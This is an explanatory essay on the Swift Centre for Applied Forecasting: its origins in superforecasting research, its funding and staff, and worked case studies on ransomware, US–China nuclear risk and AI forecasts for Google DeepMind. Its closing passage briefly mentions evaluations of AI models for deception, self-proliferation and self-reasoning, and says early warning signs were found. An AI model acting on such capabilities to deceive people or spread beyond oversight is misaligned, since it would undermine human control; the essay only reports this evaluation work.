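# The Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting: how it was founded, how it is organised and what it has published

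## What problem was the Swift Centre set up to solve?

The Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting is a London organisation that pays people with strong forecasting records to estimate how likely events are, for clients with decisions to make. Michael Story, a forecaster, founded it in 2022. Its panel includes former diplomats, military veterans and AI researchers, according to London Tech Week's *Swift Centre*, a trade-fair entry in the organisation's own words. Swift Centre's *Client Case Studies* describes work for Google DeepMind, the aerospace company Metrea and Open Nuclear Network, which tries to reduce nuclear risk.

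By 2022, researchers had spent a decade learning how to get accurate probabilities from groups of volunteers. Story had taken part in that research and then helped run the company that sells its results. He had come to think that the research had changed very few decisions.

### The Good Judgment Project

The research goes back to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected 82,000 predictions from 284 pundits between 1983 and 2003. Story described the study in *Inside the Superforecasters* (Quillette, 2015). The pundits answered three-way questions, such as whether economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay on trend. On average they did no better than chance, and those who got the most attention from the media and governments did worst.

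American intelligence agencies had reason to care about accurate forecasts, having missed the attacks of September 2001 and then credited Iraq with weapons it did not have. In 2011 their research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), opened a forecasting tournament for five university teams. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of them, the Good Judgment Project. The tournament ran until 2015 and drew more than 25,000 forecasters and over a million predictions, according to *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016). The questions resembled those that analysts get from their superiors, such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone or whether Silvio Berlusconi would be out of office before 1 January 2012.

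### Scoring a probability

A single probability forecast can rarely be called right or wrong. If someone gives an event a 20% chance and it happens, she may just have been unlucky. It is easier to judge many forecasts together. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she puts at 20% happen about one time in five, and those she puts at 70% about seven times in ten. But good calibration doesn't make forecasts useful. Someone who knows that it rains on three days in ten can forecast a 30% chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated without helping anybody decide which days to take an umbrella.

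The tournament therefore used the Brier score, which also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

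Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome also means that forecasters can expect their best score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she reports 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she reports 90%, it worsens to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as if she had reported 50%.

### What the project did and found

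*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the tournament's first two years, which included 199 questions. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of psychological and political tests. The researchers then randomly assigned them to different conditions. Some took a 45-minute course in probabilistic reasoning, which taught them to look for comparable past cases, average the estimates of several models or polls, and watch for overconfidence. Some worked alone, while others worked in online teams where they could share news and criticise each other's reasons.

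After the first year, the researchers put the 60 best performers, roughly the top 2%, into five teams of twelve. These were the first superforecasters. The table gives average scores from the second year for forecasts made early, midway and late in the period a question was open. Each score is the sum of the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for "yes" and for "no", so the scale runs from 0 to 2, and a constant answer of 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.50.

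| Group, year 2 | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Untrained people working alone began with accuracy close to that of a coin flip. Superforecasters did about as well in the first week of a question as those people did in the last, when much of the relevant news was already out. Luck cannot easily explain this. If the top 2% had only been lucky in the first year, their accuracy should have fallen back towards the average in the second. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, a later paper on the same project, found that they kept their accuracy for two years running. The design cannot separate the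 effect of talent from that of working with other top performers, because they all went into elite teams and none stayed in ordinary ones for comparison.

The project's other advantage was how it combined the estimates. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023), a review of the whole tournament, describes the steps. The team started from plain means and medians. It then gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, and finally pushed the result away from 50%, so that an average of 70% might become 90%. The last step makes sense when many people each hold a different piece of sound evidence, because each of them will be cautious and their average will be more cautious than the combined evidence warrants. Teams of superforecasters had already shared what they knew, so their averages didn't need this adjustment.

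The project won in each of the four years using these methods. Story made larger claims in 2015, saying that superforecaster teams had beaten open prediction markets by 20–35% and professional intelligence analysts by 30%. He attributed the 30% figure to unconfirmed leaks, so it should carry little weight.

### Michael Story's route to the problem

Story was a university student when he received an email headed "Philip Tetlock requests your help". He told Quillette that he and the other participants answered around 100 questions a year in return for $250 in Amazon vouchers. He qualified as a superforecaster and later joined Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project and sells forecasts and training. Good Judgment's website lists him as a Superforecaster and managing director.

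In those years, when fellow forecasters estimated the probability that Russia would do something aggressive, Story would raise their figure by 10%. He thought their analysis was sound except that it consistently underestimated Russian aggression, and correcting a known error was quicker than starting afresh. He now thinks this adjustment no longer works, because everyone has recognised how aggressive Russia is.

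In 2015 he called the idea that forecasting is a skill separate from expertise "absolutely revolutionary" for intelligence organisations, because nearly all of them recruit by regional knowledge. He said an amateur with a good forecasting record will generally beat an expert without one. Six years later he complained that this idea had not reached the people who take decisions. In 2022 he set up the Swift Centre, which by July had received $2 million from the Future Fund, a philanthropic body, according to EA Forum's *Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting*.

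### His diagnosis

Story set out the complaint in a Twitter thread on 17 January 2022. He wrote that most people with a stake in forecasting cared more about telling good forecasters and methods from bad ones than about reading the forecasts. After years of work and more than a thousand answered questions, he said, it was "surprisingly hard to find an example" of a forecast that had changed what anyone did and brought a real benefit. He expanded on this in late 2023 in *Michael Story on Making Useful Forecasts*, a podcast whose host forecasts for the Swift Centre and did not press him hard.

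Story's argument starts from the purpose of tournaments, which were designed to find out who forecasts well and why. The project's own leaders describe them similarly in *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014), as level-playing-field competitions that show which people, teams or algorithms are more accurate on which topics. For this purpose, everyone must answer the same questions, each with a fixed deadline and an outcome that nobody can dispute. Such questions are excellent for ranking people, but a minister may not need the answers. Story doesn't consider the research wasted, since somebody had to establish the basics first.

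He adds that decision makers usually have "a vague sense of concern" about some country rather than a list of well-formed questions that need probabilities. The Swift Centre's current executive director, a former Treasury official, saw the same problem in government, and writes in *Why forecasting fails decision makers* that senior officials often do not know which risks they should be looking at. Both men sell a remedy for this problem, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. But *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting*, another forecaster's list of what holds the field back, also starts with the difficulty of writing questions whose answers would affect important decisions.

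Story says that a really valuable forecast is often a warning about something the client had not thought of. If that is right, the ordinary service model, in which forecasters wait for the client's question, will miss these warnings.

A number alone may also be the wrong thing to give officials, because an official who has only next month's Covid case numbers, for example, does not know which measures to take. On the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Peterson quotes another interview with Story about the British government during the pandemic. Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, had said that some of the most useful material he received explained how the virus would probably spread and what might stop it.

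The scarcity of success stories is the weakest evidence in the case. Governments and companies rarely publish how they reached a decision, and forecasting groups that advise them say confidentiality prevents them from sharing their best examples. That may be true, but it also means outsiders can't tell whether the field has had any successes.

Story's last point is that a forecast must be worth more to its user than it costs to make. Otherwise, he asks, "what are we doing?" A made-up example shows how demanding this is. A firm can pay £100,000 to insure against a loss of £1 million, and if it cares only about averages, it should insure when the chance of the loss is above 10%. A forecast that moves its estimate from 30% to 35% is worth nothing to the firm, however accurate, because the firm insures either way. A forecast that moves the estimate from 12% to 6% changes the decision and saves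 £40,000 on average. But if that forecast cost £50,000, the firm would lose £10,000 on average by buying it. Accuracy adds value here only when it changes a decision, which is why Story stresses getting close to the client and keeping costs low so much.

### The rival explanation

Many forecasters blame the customer, saying that institutions are uneasy with probabilities, which feel like gambling. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting*, an essay on the lack of explanations in crowd forecasts, cites academic support for a version of this view. The article it cites, in the journal *Intelligence and National Security*, located the "most fundamental" problem in the decision makers themselves.

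Story, the centre's executive director, accepts that the aversion exists and can be a barrier, but he replies that some institutions adopted forecasting and then dropped it. He argues that they had evidently overcome any aversion, so they must have found the product inadequate. His essay cites an internal forecasting market that the British government closed and another that American intelligence ended.

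The reply is good but not decisive, because the official who sponsors a forecasting platform may never meet the official who would have to act on its output, and the second may still dislike percentages. According to the same essay, if an adviser puts a raw percentage into a paper for a secretary of state, the minister's private office or a senior official will probably send it back as too technical. The two explanations can both be true, but they call for different fixes, because better questions would not stop a private office from removing numbers.

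### Why not simply open a market?

A prediction market seems to avoid the cost problem. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of $0.60 implies a 60% chance. Anyone with a question could open a market and read the probability from the price.

Story objects that traders want something in return for their time and do not come to supply information to the person who asked. In Britain, where such betting is legal, the Betfair Exchange offers markets on many unusual subjects and hardly anyone trades in them, so he doubts the American view that the law is the main obstacle. Companies that have run internal markets nearly always tell him that staff bet happily on amusing questions but hardly trade at all when the company asks whether a merger will go through or how the next quarter will look.

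Company markets have a better record than that suggests. Google's internal market collected over 175,000 predictions from more than 10,000 employees, according to *Asking Better Questions* (2023), and *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023) cites Cowgill and Zitzewitz's finding that large companies have used such markets successfully in their decisions. Company markets therefore don't always stay empty. This is weaker evidence against Story's narrower point, because the total doesn't show whether the 175,000 predictions were spread evenly or concentrated on the entertaining questions.

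His remark that there is little demand to take part in public markets now looks wrong, at least for the United States. By 2026 Kalshi and Polymarket, where people bet real money on world events, had far more public attention than in 2023, and government officials had begun to cite prediction markets. But people who bet on questions they enjoy will not bet on a supplier's bankruptcy or a clause in a trade agreement unless someone pays them to. A client can do that by putting money into the market so that informed traders expect a profit, and can then compare the cost with the fee for a panel.

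The Good Judgment Project ran polls of forecasters and prediction markets side by side. Mellers and colleagues report in their 2023 review that the best polls, combined with the best algorithms, were often at least as accurate as the markets. Markets are also poorly suited to producing the warnings and explanations that Story thinks clients need most. Trading on the chance of an unlikely disaster years away ties up money for a tiny return, and a trader who explains her reasoning before placing her bets lets others take the profit.

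## Who founded and paid for it, and how is it organised?

Story founded the Swift Centre to produce forecasts that would be worth more to their users than they cost, but it began with a donor's money. It took its legal form and received its first grant in the spring of 2022.

The Swift Centre reportedly became a company on 25 March 2022, with a registered office in London. It is a private company limited by guarantee, a form that many British clubs, charities and campaign groups use. Such a company has members instead of shareholders, and each member promises to pay a small fixed sum, often £1, if it closes with debts. Because it has no shares to sell to investors, it has to fund itself through grants, fees or loans.

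Being limited by guarantee does not make a company a charity. The EA Forum describes the Swift Centre as a nonprofit, but English law has no such category, and a company limited by guarantee may pay profits to its members unless its articles forbid it. A charity must exist only for purposes the law counts as charitable, such as education or the relief of poverty, and must benefit the public. It gets tax relief and is regulated by the Charity Commission. The Swift Centre on the Commission's register is a different organisation, a youth centre in Plaistow, east London.

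### The Future Fund's $2 million

The Future Fund belonged to the FTX Foundation, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and paid for projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It opened to the public in late February 2022 and by July had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022) lists among them $2 million for the launch of the Swift Centre. The update counts awards of this kind up to mid-June, so the fund decided to make the award at most a few months before or after the company was formed.

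The award was a regrant, meaning that the fund paid it on the recommendation of someone outside its staff. The fund had given more than 100 outsiders budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, hoping they would know of projects its staff would miss. The staff checked each recommendation mainly for possible harms, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually answered within 72 hours.

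The $2 million shows only that one trusted person believed in the project and that the fund's staff saw no strong reason to object. The staff did not claim to have studied each proposal in depth. They also paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants, which gave regrantors a reason to look for good founders and some reason to spend. The grant was still large for the scheme, which made 168 regrants totalling about $31 million, only 11 of them for $500,000 or more.

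The $2 million was for launch costs, including salaries for a director and a team of expert forecasters. The team would forecast trends in charts from Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics on subjects such as health, energy and poverty, and answer other questions relevant to the long-term future. Beckstead and colleagues say it would focus particularly on explaining the "why" of each estimate. This fits Story's belief that officials can do little with a number alone, but the choice of subject fits his argument less well, because a forecast of something like world energy use is not made for a client who has a decision to make.

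The fund also paid for similar forecasts elsewhere. In 2022 it gave a grant to Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, for estimates of 30 Our World in Data measures 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 years ahead. The measures included the number of objects launched into space, the cost of sequencing a human genome and the number of chickens slaughtered for meat. Nearly 20 professional forecasters answered 20 of the questions and explained their reasons, while the platform's other members could answer all 30. Good Judgment, which Metaculus describes as another grant recipient, chose ten of the professionals' questions. The Swift Centre was therefore one of several groups the fund supported to forecast much the same material, and Metaculus shared its emphasis on reasons.

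### The collapse of the fund

In November 2022, FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and the exchange could not repay them because billions of dollars had gone to a trading firm that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also controlled. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund would probably not be able to honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A year later, a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

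An organisation with a Future Fund grant could lose any instalments still due, and the people managing the bankruptcy could ask it to return money already paid. Neither is documented for the Swift Centre. EA Forum states that the centre "has received" the $2 million as of July 2022, four months before the collapse, but the fund's announcement gave no payment dates. The centre survived and later found other funders and clients.

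### Staff and panel

Story is the founder and director. James Newport is executive director, and Eleanor Parr works in operations. The paid outside panel does most of the forecasting.

By his own account, Newport, who wrote *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, held two posts at the Treasury. He was head of development policy, and as a senior adviser he led on the economic and financial response to the war in Ukraine and on the modelling and allocation of Britain's aid budget. He was also head of strategy at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body that advised on data and AI. His master's dissertation at University College London tested by experiment whether Bayesian reasoning, a formal way of revising a probability as evidence comes in, could improve the forecasts of British policy officials and analysts, who are among the centre's intended customers.

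He was also head of policy at ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI systems, and co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, a set of policy proposals that includes a 20-year halt to developing superintelligence. He co-founded Looking for Growth, which he describes as a political movement for growth in the UK, and is chief technology officer of Praxis, an AI-based assessment platform for schools.

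The centre calls its forecasters impartial. Newport's commitments do not contradict that, because the panel members make their own estimates and one person's opinion can hardly shift a group's median. Staff have more influence over which questions the panel gets, who sits on it and how the report presents the answers. They also decide which work to accept. When a critic suggested that helping AI companies might do more harm than good, Newport cited his time at ControlAI as evidence that the centre would not take on work it believed to be harmful. His views evidently affect which projects the centre chooses, so a client who wants advice on AI policy has good reason to ask about them.

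Panel members qualify through their forecasting records, and the centre then picks a team to suit each job. For Google DeepMind, it says it chose "top forecasters with relevant AI experience". Other members come from the financial industry. Story has ranked a good forecasting record above expertise, but his organisation looks for people with both for a job like DeepMind's.

"Top forecaster" is a looser standard than the one Metaculus sets for its professionals, who must have scored in the top 2% of the platform's forecasters, answered at least 75 questions whose outcomes are now known, and forecast for a year or more in several subject areas. They also need a history of explaining their estimates. Rules like these let a client see what the label means. They matter most for a small panel, because one or two weak members make up a larger share of it.

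### What it sells, and to whom

The centre's services differ mainly in how much of the work the client's own people do. A client can hand over its questions and receive a written report with forecasts and reasons, which the centre can update later. Google DeepMind bought a version of this service for a paper on AI capabilities, and its staff could follow the analysis on the centre's online platform and ask the forecasters questions as they worked. A client can also supply the experts and have the centre run the session, as it did at a conference that Open Nuclear Network organised. The centre also trains people to forecast for themselves.

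Joint work falls between these, with panel members and the client's experts making estimates together. The aerospace company Metrea, for example, already had a skilled team watching local and global risks to its business in a volatile region. Its analysts knew the business and the region, while the centre's forecasters brought a wider view of events. The two groups met online and in person to identify and estimate the risks, and the centre then wrote a final report. A company may prefer this arrangement because outsiders can easily miss what matters to it. The drawback is that employees whose projects depend on a region may be too hopeful about it, which is a reason to include outsiders.

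Swift Centre writes that the report enabled Metrea to plan for the region with greater confidence. In a testimonial on the same page, Christian Holland of Metrea says the project dealt with risks to one of the company's biggest sources of revenue. He praises the team for working to understand what the probabilities would mean for the business as well as the percentages themselves. He thought the process was excellent training and expected the results to be "a very useful adjunct to our future decision making". He wrote this before he could know whether the forecasts would change a decision, and the page exists to attract more customers.

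The client list comes from the centre itself, though outside evidence supports some of it. Google DeepMind's paper is public, and an Open Nuclear Network staff member supplied a testimonial. Newport also names the British government and leading AI companies as clients. In 2026 he said that the centre was advising a minister's team on a central piece of its policy, and that he would soon join an influential decision-making committee on secondment. He named neither the minister nor the committee, so outsiders cannot tell what the centre advised or whether anyone followed the advice.

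### Grants and fees

Another philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in 2025, has supported the centre at least twice. Open Philanthropy's *Swift Centre Forecasting Workshops* records a grant of $200,000 for a series of workshops for British policymakers and a public report on what they covered. Its *Swift Centre Alternative Protein Forecasting* records a contract of $115,200 for forecasts about alternatives to animal products. The funder classed this as an "experimental contract", a type it vets less than others and uses to learn about new approaches.

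These announcements and the Future Fund's award total $2,315,200. But Newport denies that the centre has received millions in funding, and says that most of its earnings have come from projects for organisations that wanted forecasts to inform their decisions. He was responding to *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, an essay by a former top-ranked user of Manifold, a play-money forecasting site. The essay put effective altruist spending on forecasting at nearly $100 million and listed the Swift Centre among the groups that had received millions. Its author accepted the correction, apparently on Newport's word, and neither gave a figure for the centre's income.

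Newport's statement and the announcements could both be accurate if the Future Fund paid only part of its award, or if the centre had to give some back. Newport did not offer that explanation. He may also have been using "funding" in a narrower sense, or thinking only of more recent years.

The uncertainty makes a large difference to his claim about earnings. If the centre received and kept all the announced money, client projects must have brought in more than $2.3 million to be the larger share. If nothing came from the Future Fund and there were no other grants, about $315,000 would have been enough. That threshold falls to $200,000 if the protein contract counts as a client project, and the contract alone would supply more than half of that. Counting it this way is reasonable because Open Philanthropy was paying for forecasts.

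The split matters because a client who pays from its own budget has presumably judged the forecasts to be worth the price. Foundation-funded workshops are not evidence of this, since officials may attend a subsidised event that they would never have paid for. Newport believes that forecasting has had too much philanthropic money, most of it misspent on platforms and research, and that hardly anyone has paid to bring forecasts into real decisions. The essay's author agrees about the platforms, and argues that if forecasting were useful, most of the money would go directly to teams of forecasters or to markets on important questions. The $2 million award was a rare example of funding for a team.

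The centre's accounts may not show its income. A company limited by guarantee must file accounts every year with Companies House, the public register of British companies, but a small company can leave out its profit-and-loss account, which shows income.

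## How does it turn a decision maker's concern into a forecast?

The Swift Centre first breaks a client's concern into questions, each with a deadline and a rule for resolving it. A client worried about cyberattacks might ask, "Will ransomware get worse?", but forecasters can't answer that without a period, a measure and a source for checking the outcome. The forecasters then answer each question separately. They start from the base rate, or how often such things have happened before, adjust it for whatever is different this time, and write down their reasons. The centre combines their estimates into one figure and describes the spread and the disagreements behind it.

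Swift Centre's *UK Ransomware forecasts*, published in April 2025, shows each of these steps and several ways in which they can go wrong.

### From a worry to four questions

Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals an organisation's files so that the attackers can demand payment. The worry was that attacks on British organisations would increase, that AI would make them easier, and that one attack might stop an essential service. The centre turned this into four main questions. Two of them used outside figures, from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber agency, and from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks for AI models.

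| Question | Combined estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware attacks reported to the NCSC, September 2024 to August 2025 | 341 | 276 to 431 |
| An AI model solves at least 30% of Cybench without human guidance before 30 August 2025 | 39% | 20% to 55% |
| An attack puts critical national infrastructure out of action for seven days or more before the same date | 13% | 4% to 25% |
| Average ransom payment | £976,000 | £649,000 to £1.6 million |

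The ranges in the first and last rows are 80% intervals, meaning the panel thought there was an 80% chance that the true number would fall inside them. The ranges in the middle rows show how much the individual forecasters' probabilities differed.

Making a question precise usually means replacing what the client cares about with something countable. The Record's *Ransomware attacks hit record level in UK, according to neglected official data* says that British victims do not have to report ransomware attacks to the police, and that criminals' websites list only some of the victims who refused to pay. A rise in reports could therefore mean more attacks or more willingness to report them.

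### Base rates and adjustments

The NCSC had received 297 ransomware reports in 2022–23 and 317 in 2023–24. The same percentage growth for another year would give 338, so the panel's forecast of 341 is close to the trend. One forecaster's baseline was that "things stay pretty similar", and most of the others broadly agreed.

They disagreed more about what might break the trend. One doubted that the war in Ukraine mattered much, because reports seemed to have levelled off around 2022, and thought ordinary criminals were responsible for most attacks. Another expected AI to help attackers more than defenders, though the NCSC's *Risk facing UK widely underestimated* had recently predicted the opposite. The panel allowed more for a surge than for a fall, so its interval extends 90 reports above the central estimate and 65 below.

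The forecasters had fewer past cases to use for the infrastructure question. They discussed six earlier attacks, beginning with WannaCry in 2017, which forced at least 80 NHS hospital trusts to cancel or divert services. One forecaster thought that only four of the six would have met the seven-day rule. That is about 0.5 a year, so with four months left the chance was roughly 0.5 × 4/12, or 17%. Another counted all six and got 22.8%. Others thought both figures were much too high, because seven days is a very long outage and only the most prominent cases would become public.

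The two base rates differ because the forecasters interpreted the rule differently, not because they disagreed about cybercrime. A client who saw only the combined 13% could not know this. With the written reasons, the client can see that the question needs rewording, and knowing that may be more useful than having a better probability.

### What a conditional forecast adds

A conditional forecast is the probability of one event if another happens. For someone choosing between actions, the most useful conditional forecasts give the probability of an outcome under each action.

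The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) gives an example from the Cuban missile crisis. The hawks among President Kennedy's advisers favoured whatever was most likely to force the Soviet missiles out of Cuba, even at a small risk of disaster. The doves wanted to minimise the risk of nuclear war, even if their option was less likely to remove the missiles. To compare the options, Kennedy needed at least two conditional forecasts for each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an air strike had a 90% chance of removing the missiles and a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war, while a blockade had chances of 60% and 1%. Kennedy would then have to decide whether a 30-point higher chance of removing the missiles was worth a 4-point higher chance of nuclear war.

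The centre had used conditional forecasts before. For example, Swift Centre's *The consequences of Russia using a nuclear weapon* gave a 58% chance that a NATO country would enter Ukraine offensively within 90 days of a Russian nuclear attack. In the ransomware exercise, the centre asked the panel how many reports the NCSC would receive if an AI model passed 30% on Cybench in time. The panel forecast 353, with an 80% interval of 286 to 446.

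The centre did not give a figure for the case where no model passed, but the other numbers imply one. The overall estimate should be the average of the two cases, weighted by their probabilities:

341 = 0.39 × 353 + 0.61 × x

This gives x ≈ 333. If the centre used medians, this figure is only an approximation, because medians, unlike means, do not combine in this way.

The two cases differ by about 20 reports a year, while the interval around the main forecast is 155 reports wide. A company would probably not buy different defences because of this difference. The forecasters' reasoning was that two-thirds of the reporting year had already passed, so a model that reached the threshold on 25 August would have had almost no time to affect the total. The small gap is therefore weak evidence of how much AI might matter over several years.

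The gap also does not measure how many attacks AI would cause. A conditional forecast describes what is likely in worlds where the condition holds, and those worlds may differ in other ways too. For example, pavements are more likely to be wet when people are carrying umbrellas, but the umbrellas don't cause this. One panel member made a similar point about Cybench, saying that a pass would mostly show how motivated its authors were to update their leaderboard.

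The same difficulty came up when the centre asked how the number of attacks would affect the average ransom. One forecaster first thought more attacks would mean smaller targets and lower payments. But attacks and payments seemed to have risen together in the past, so the forecaster expected a modest increase. Others expected a decrease. A link in past data is enough to predict one number from the other, but an official who wants to reduce payments needs to know how her policy would affect them.

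Asking about the policy directly helps but does not remove the problem. Governments are more likely to ban ransom payments when attacks are getting worse, so forecasters told to assume a ban may also assume a worse threat. It is better to ask them to suppose that ministers decide by tossing a coin, because the decision then does not depend on the threat.

### What happened to the ransomware forecast

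The forecasters complained about the data throughout. The NCSC had published no absolute numbers before 2022–23 and did not separate attacks by states from attacks by criminals. Its 2024 review gave no figures for downtime, and one forecaster found it "completely unclear" how many organisations counted as critical national infrastructure.

The Cybench question had a different weakness, because it depended on updates to a leaderboard as well as on AI progress. The best model on the leaderboard, OpenAI's o3-mini, had solved 22.5% of the tasks, or nine out of 40. Reaching 30% would take only three more, which one forecaster thought could happen by chance. But the leaderboard rarely changed. Another forecaster was 95% sure that capable models would exist by August 2025, yet gave the question only 45%. Those figures imply a chance of about 47% that the leaderboard would record such a model if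 it existed. The panel's forecast of 39% was therefore a poor guide to at least this member's view of AI progress.

The outcome of the main question is less clear than its wording suggested. During the forecast year the NCSC received 1,727 tips about incidents of all kinds and gave support in 429 cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK*, a news report on the agency's 2025 review. These totals are not limited to ransomware, so they do not show whether 341 was close. CPO Magazine's *UK NCSC Annual Report* describes the review's new information on ransomware as limited.

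A similar, later figure cannot resolve the forecast either. Report Fraud, a British reporting service, heard from 323 organisations hit by ransomware between April 2025 and March 2026, according to Simonstone Parish Council's *Don't pay the ransom* (2026). However, it is a different body, and the two years overlap by only five months. The data protection regulator also counts ransomware incidents reported to it. The Record found no case of a government department citing those figures in public. A question tied to the regulator's figures might have been easier to settle.

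On infrastructure, the NCSC recorded no "national emergency", its category for incidents such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure. This suggests the answer is "no", although the question was specifically about a seven-day outage. Hackers did attack Marks & Spencer and the Co-op that spring. Both sell food, which the government lists as a critical sector, so people could still dispute the answer under the vague definition the forecasters had complained about.

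Judging by the agency's numbers, the panel's main question also seems to have been the wrong one. The NCSC handled 429 incidents, compared with 430 the previous year, but the number it classed as nationally significant rose from 89 to 204. An official who read that reports would increase modestly could have concluded that the year ahead would be much like the last. The centre did ask about severity, but its threshold was too high to capture most of this change.

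### The US–China nuclear study

*U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2026) linked conditional forecasts into a network to find which events would most increase that risk. Junyang Hu and Karim Kamel work for PAX sapiens, the foundation that runs Open Nuclear Network, so the Swift Centre wrote the study with its client.

Twenty subject experts and professional forecasters took part in two workshops, after training intended to improve their accuracy. They first estimated the chance of a nuclear exchange between the two countries before 2030, and their combined estimate was 1.3%. They then used an anonymous platform to propose and vote on factors that could lead to an exchange. They chose the deployment of American nuclear weapons in the Indo-Pacific as the most important factor, then chose the events most likely to lead to it. Finally, each participant privately estimated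 the probability of every event and of every link between them.

The organisers combined these estimates with a geometric mean, which multiplies the estimates together and takes the nth root for n people. If three people say 0.5%, 1% and 8%, the geometric mean is 1.6%, while the ordinary average is 3.2%. This stops one high estimate from dominating the result, but it also gives little weight to the most alarmed person, who might be right. The spread of individual estimates would help readers judge whether this matters, but Hu and colleagues publish only the combined figures.

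They put the chance of a nuclear exchange at 3.4% if the United States deploys nuclear weapons in the region and 1.1% if it does not. They do not state an overall probability of deployment, but it follows from the same weighted average as before. If p is the chance of deployment:

1.3 = 3.4p + 1.1(1 − p)

This gives p = 0.2/2.3, or about 9%. Rounding affects this result a lot because the numbers are so close together. The published 1.3% could be anything from 1.25% to 1.35%, and the other two figures are rounded to the same precision, so p could be anywhere from about 4% to 13%. The estimates for individual events suggest a similar answer of about 9.5%. The model starts from a 3.8% chance of deployment if a given event does not occur, and the eight events together add nearly six points.

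| Event before 2030 | Chance of event | Chance of US deployment if it happens | Chance of nuclear exchange if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| China attacks Taiwan and gains control | 4% | 38% | 2.0% |
| China attacks Taiwan and fails to gain control | 7% | 15% | 1.5% |
| Korean conflict kills 100 or more | 9.2% | 19% | 1.6% |
| Japan in conflict with China or North Korea, 100 or more deaths | 4% | 12% | 1.4% |
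| China–Philippines conflict kills 100 or more | 11% | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| China drives a rival from a South China Sea outpost | 15% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| China drops its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first | 7.9% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| Either country resumes nuclear testing | 7.2% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| China–India conflict kills 1,000 or more | 3.9% | 6.2% | 1.3% |

The first two rows split an 11% chance of a major attack using the panel's estimate that it would have a 36% chance of success. The table distinguishes the most likely crisis from the most dangerous one, which helps someone with limited time to prepare. A clash over an outpost is almost four times as likely as a Chinese takeover of Taiwan, but it barely changes the nuclear risk.

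The Taiwan figures are probably too low, however, because in the model a crisis raises the chance of a nuclear exchange only by making deployment more likely. For a Chinese takeover, the published 2.0% comes from 0.38 × 3.4% + 0.62 × 1.1%. If China conquered Taiwan and the United States deployed no nuclear weapons in the region, the model would therefore put the risk at 1.1%, the same as without any crisis. That is hard to believe, because Hu and colleagues themselves expect a major war over Taiwan to draw in American forces, and the United States could use long-range nuclear weapons without deploying any nearby.

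The study's main finding, that deployment amplifies the risk more than anything else, comes partly from its design. Participants voted for deployment as the main route to war, and the model then sent every crisis along that route. The study says that it omits other routes, such as cyber operations and failures of early-warning systems, and that its results should not be treated as standalone estimates of the risk.

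A president deciding whether to deploy the weapons also could not treat the gap between 3.4% and 1.1% as the effect of deploying them, because presidents would be most likely to deploy them in a crisis, when war is already more likely. Hu and colleagues say that experts still dispute whether such deployments deter an enemy or provoke one. A more useful pair of forecasts would assume a war over Taiwan in both cases and vary only the deployment.

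The study cites the 1% baseline from an earlier exercise with about 150 participants as some reassurance about its own figure of 1.3%. But *Expert Forecasts of Nuclear Risk*, a summary of that exercise, attributes the 1% to the superforecasters alone and gives 5% for the nuclear experts. It also describes both figures as estimates of the risk of nuclear catastrophe overall. The similarity between the 1% and 1.3% figures is therefore weak evidence that 1.3% is right.

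### The forecasts for Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind wanted forecasts about AI. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024) reports tests of the company's Gemini 1.0 models in four areas: persuasion and deception, cyber-security, the ability to spread and sustain themselves without human help, and the ability to reason about themselves. The tests showed no strong dangerous capabilities, but some early warning signs. The centre's panel forecast how such capabilities would develop.

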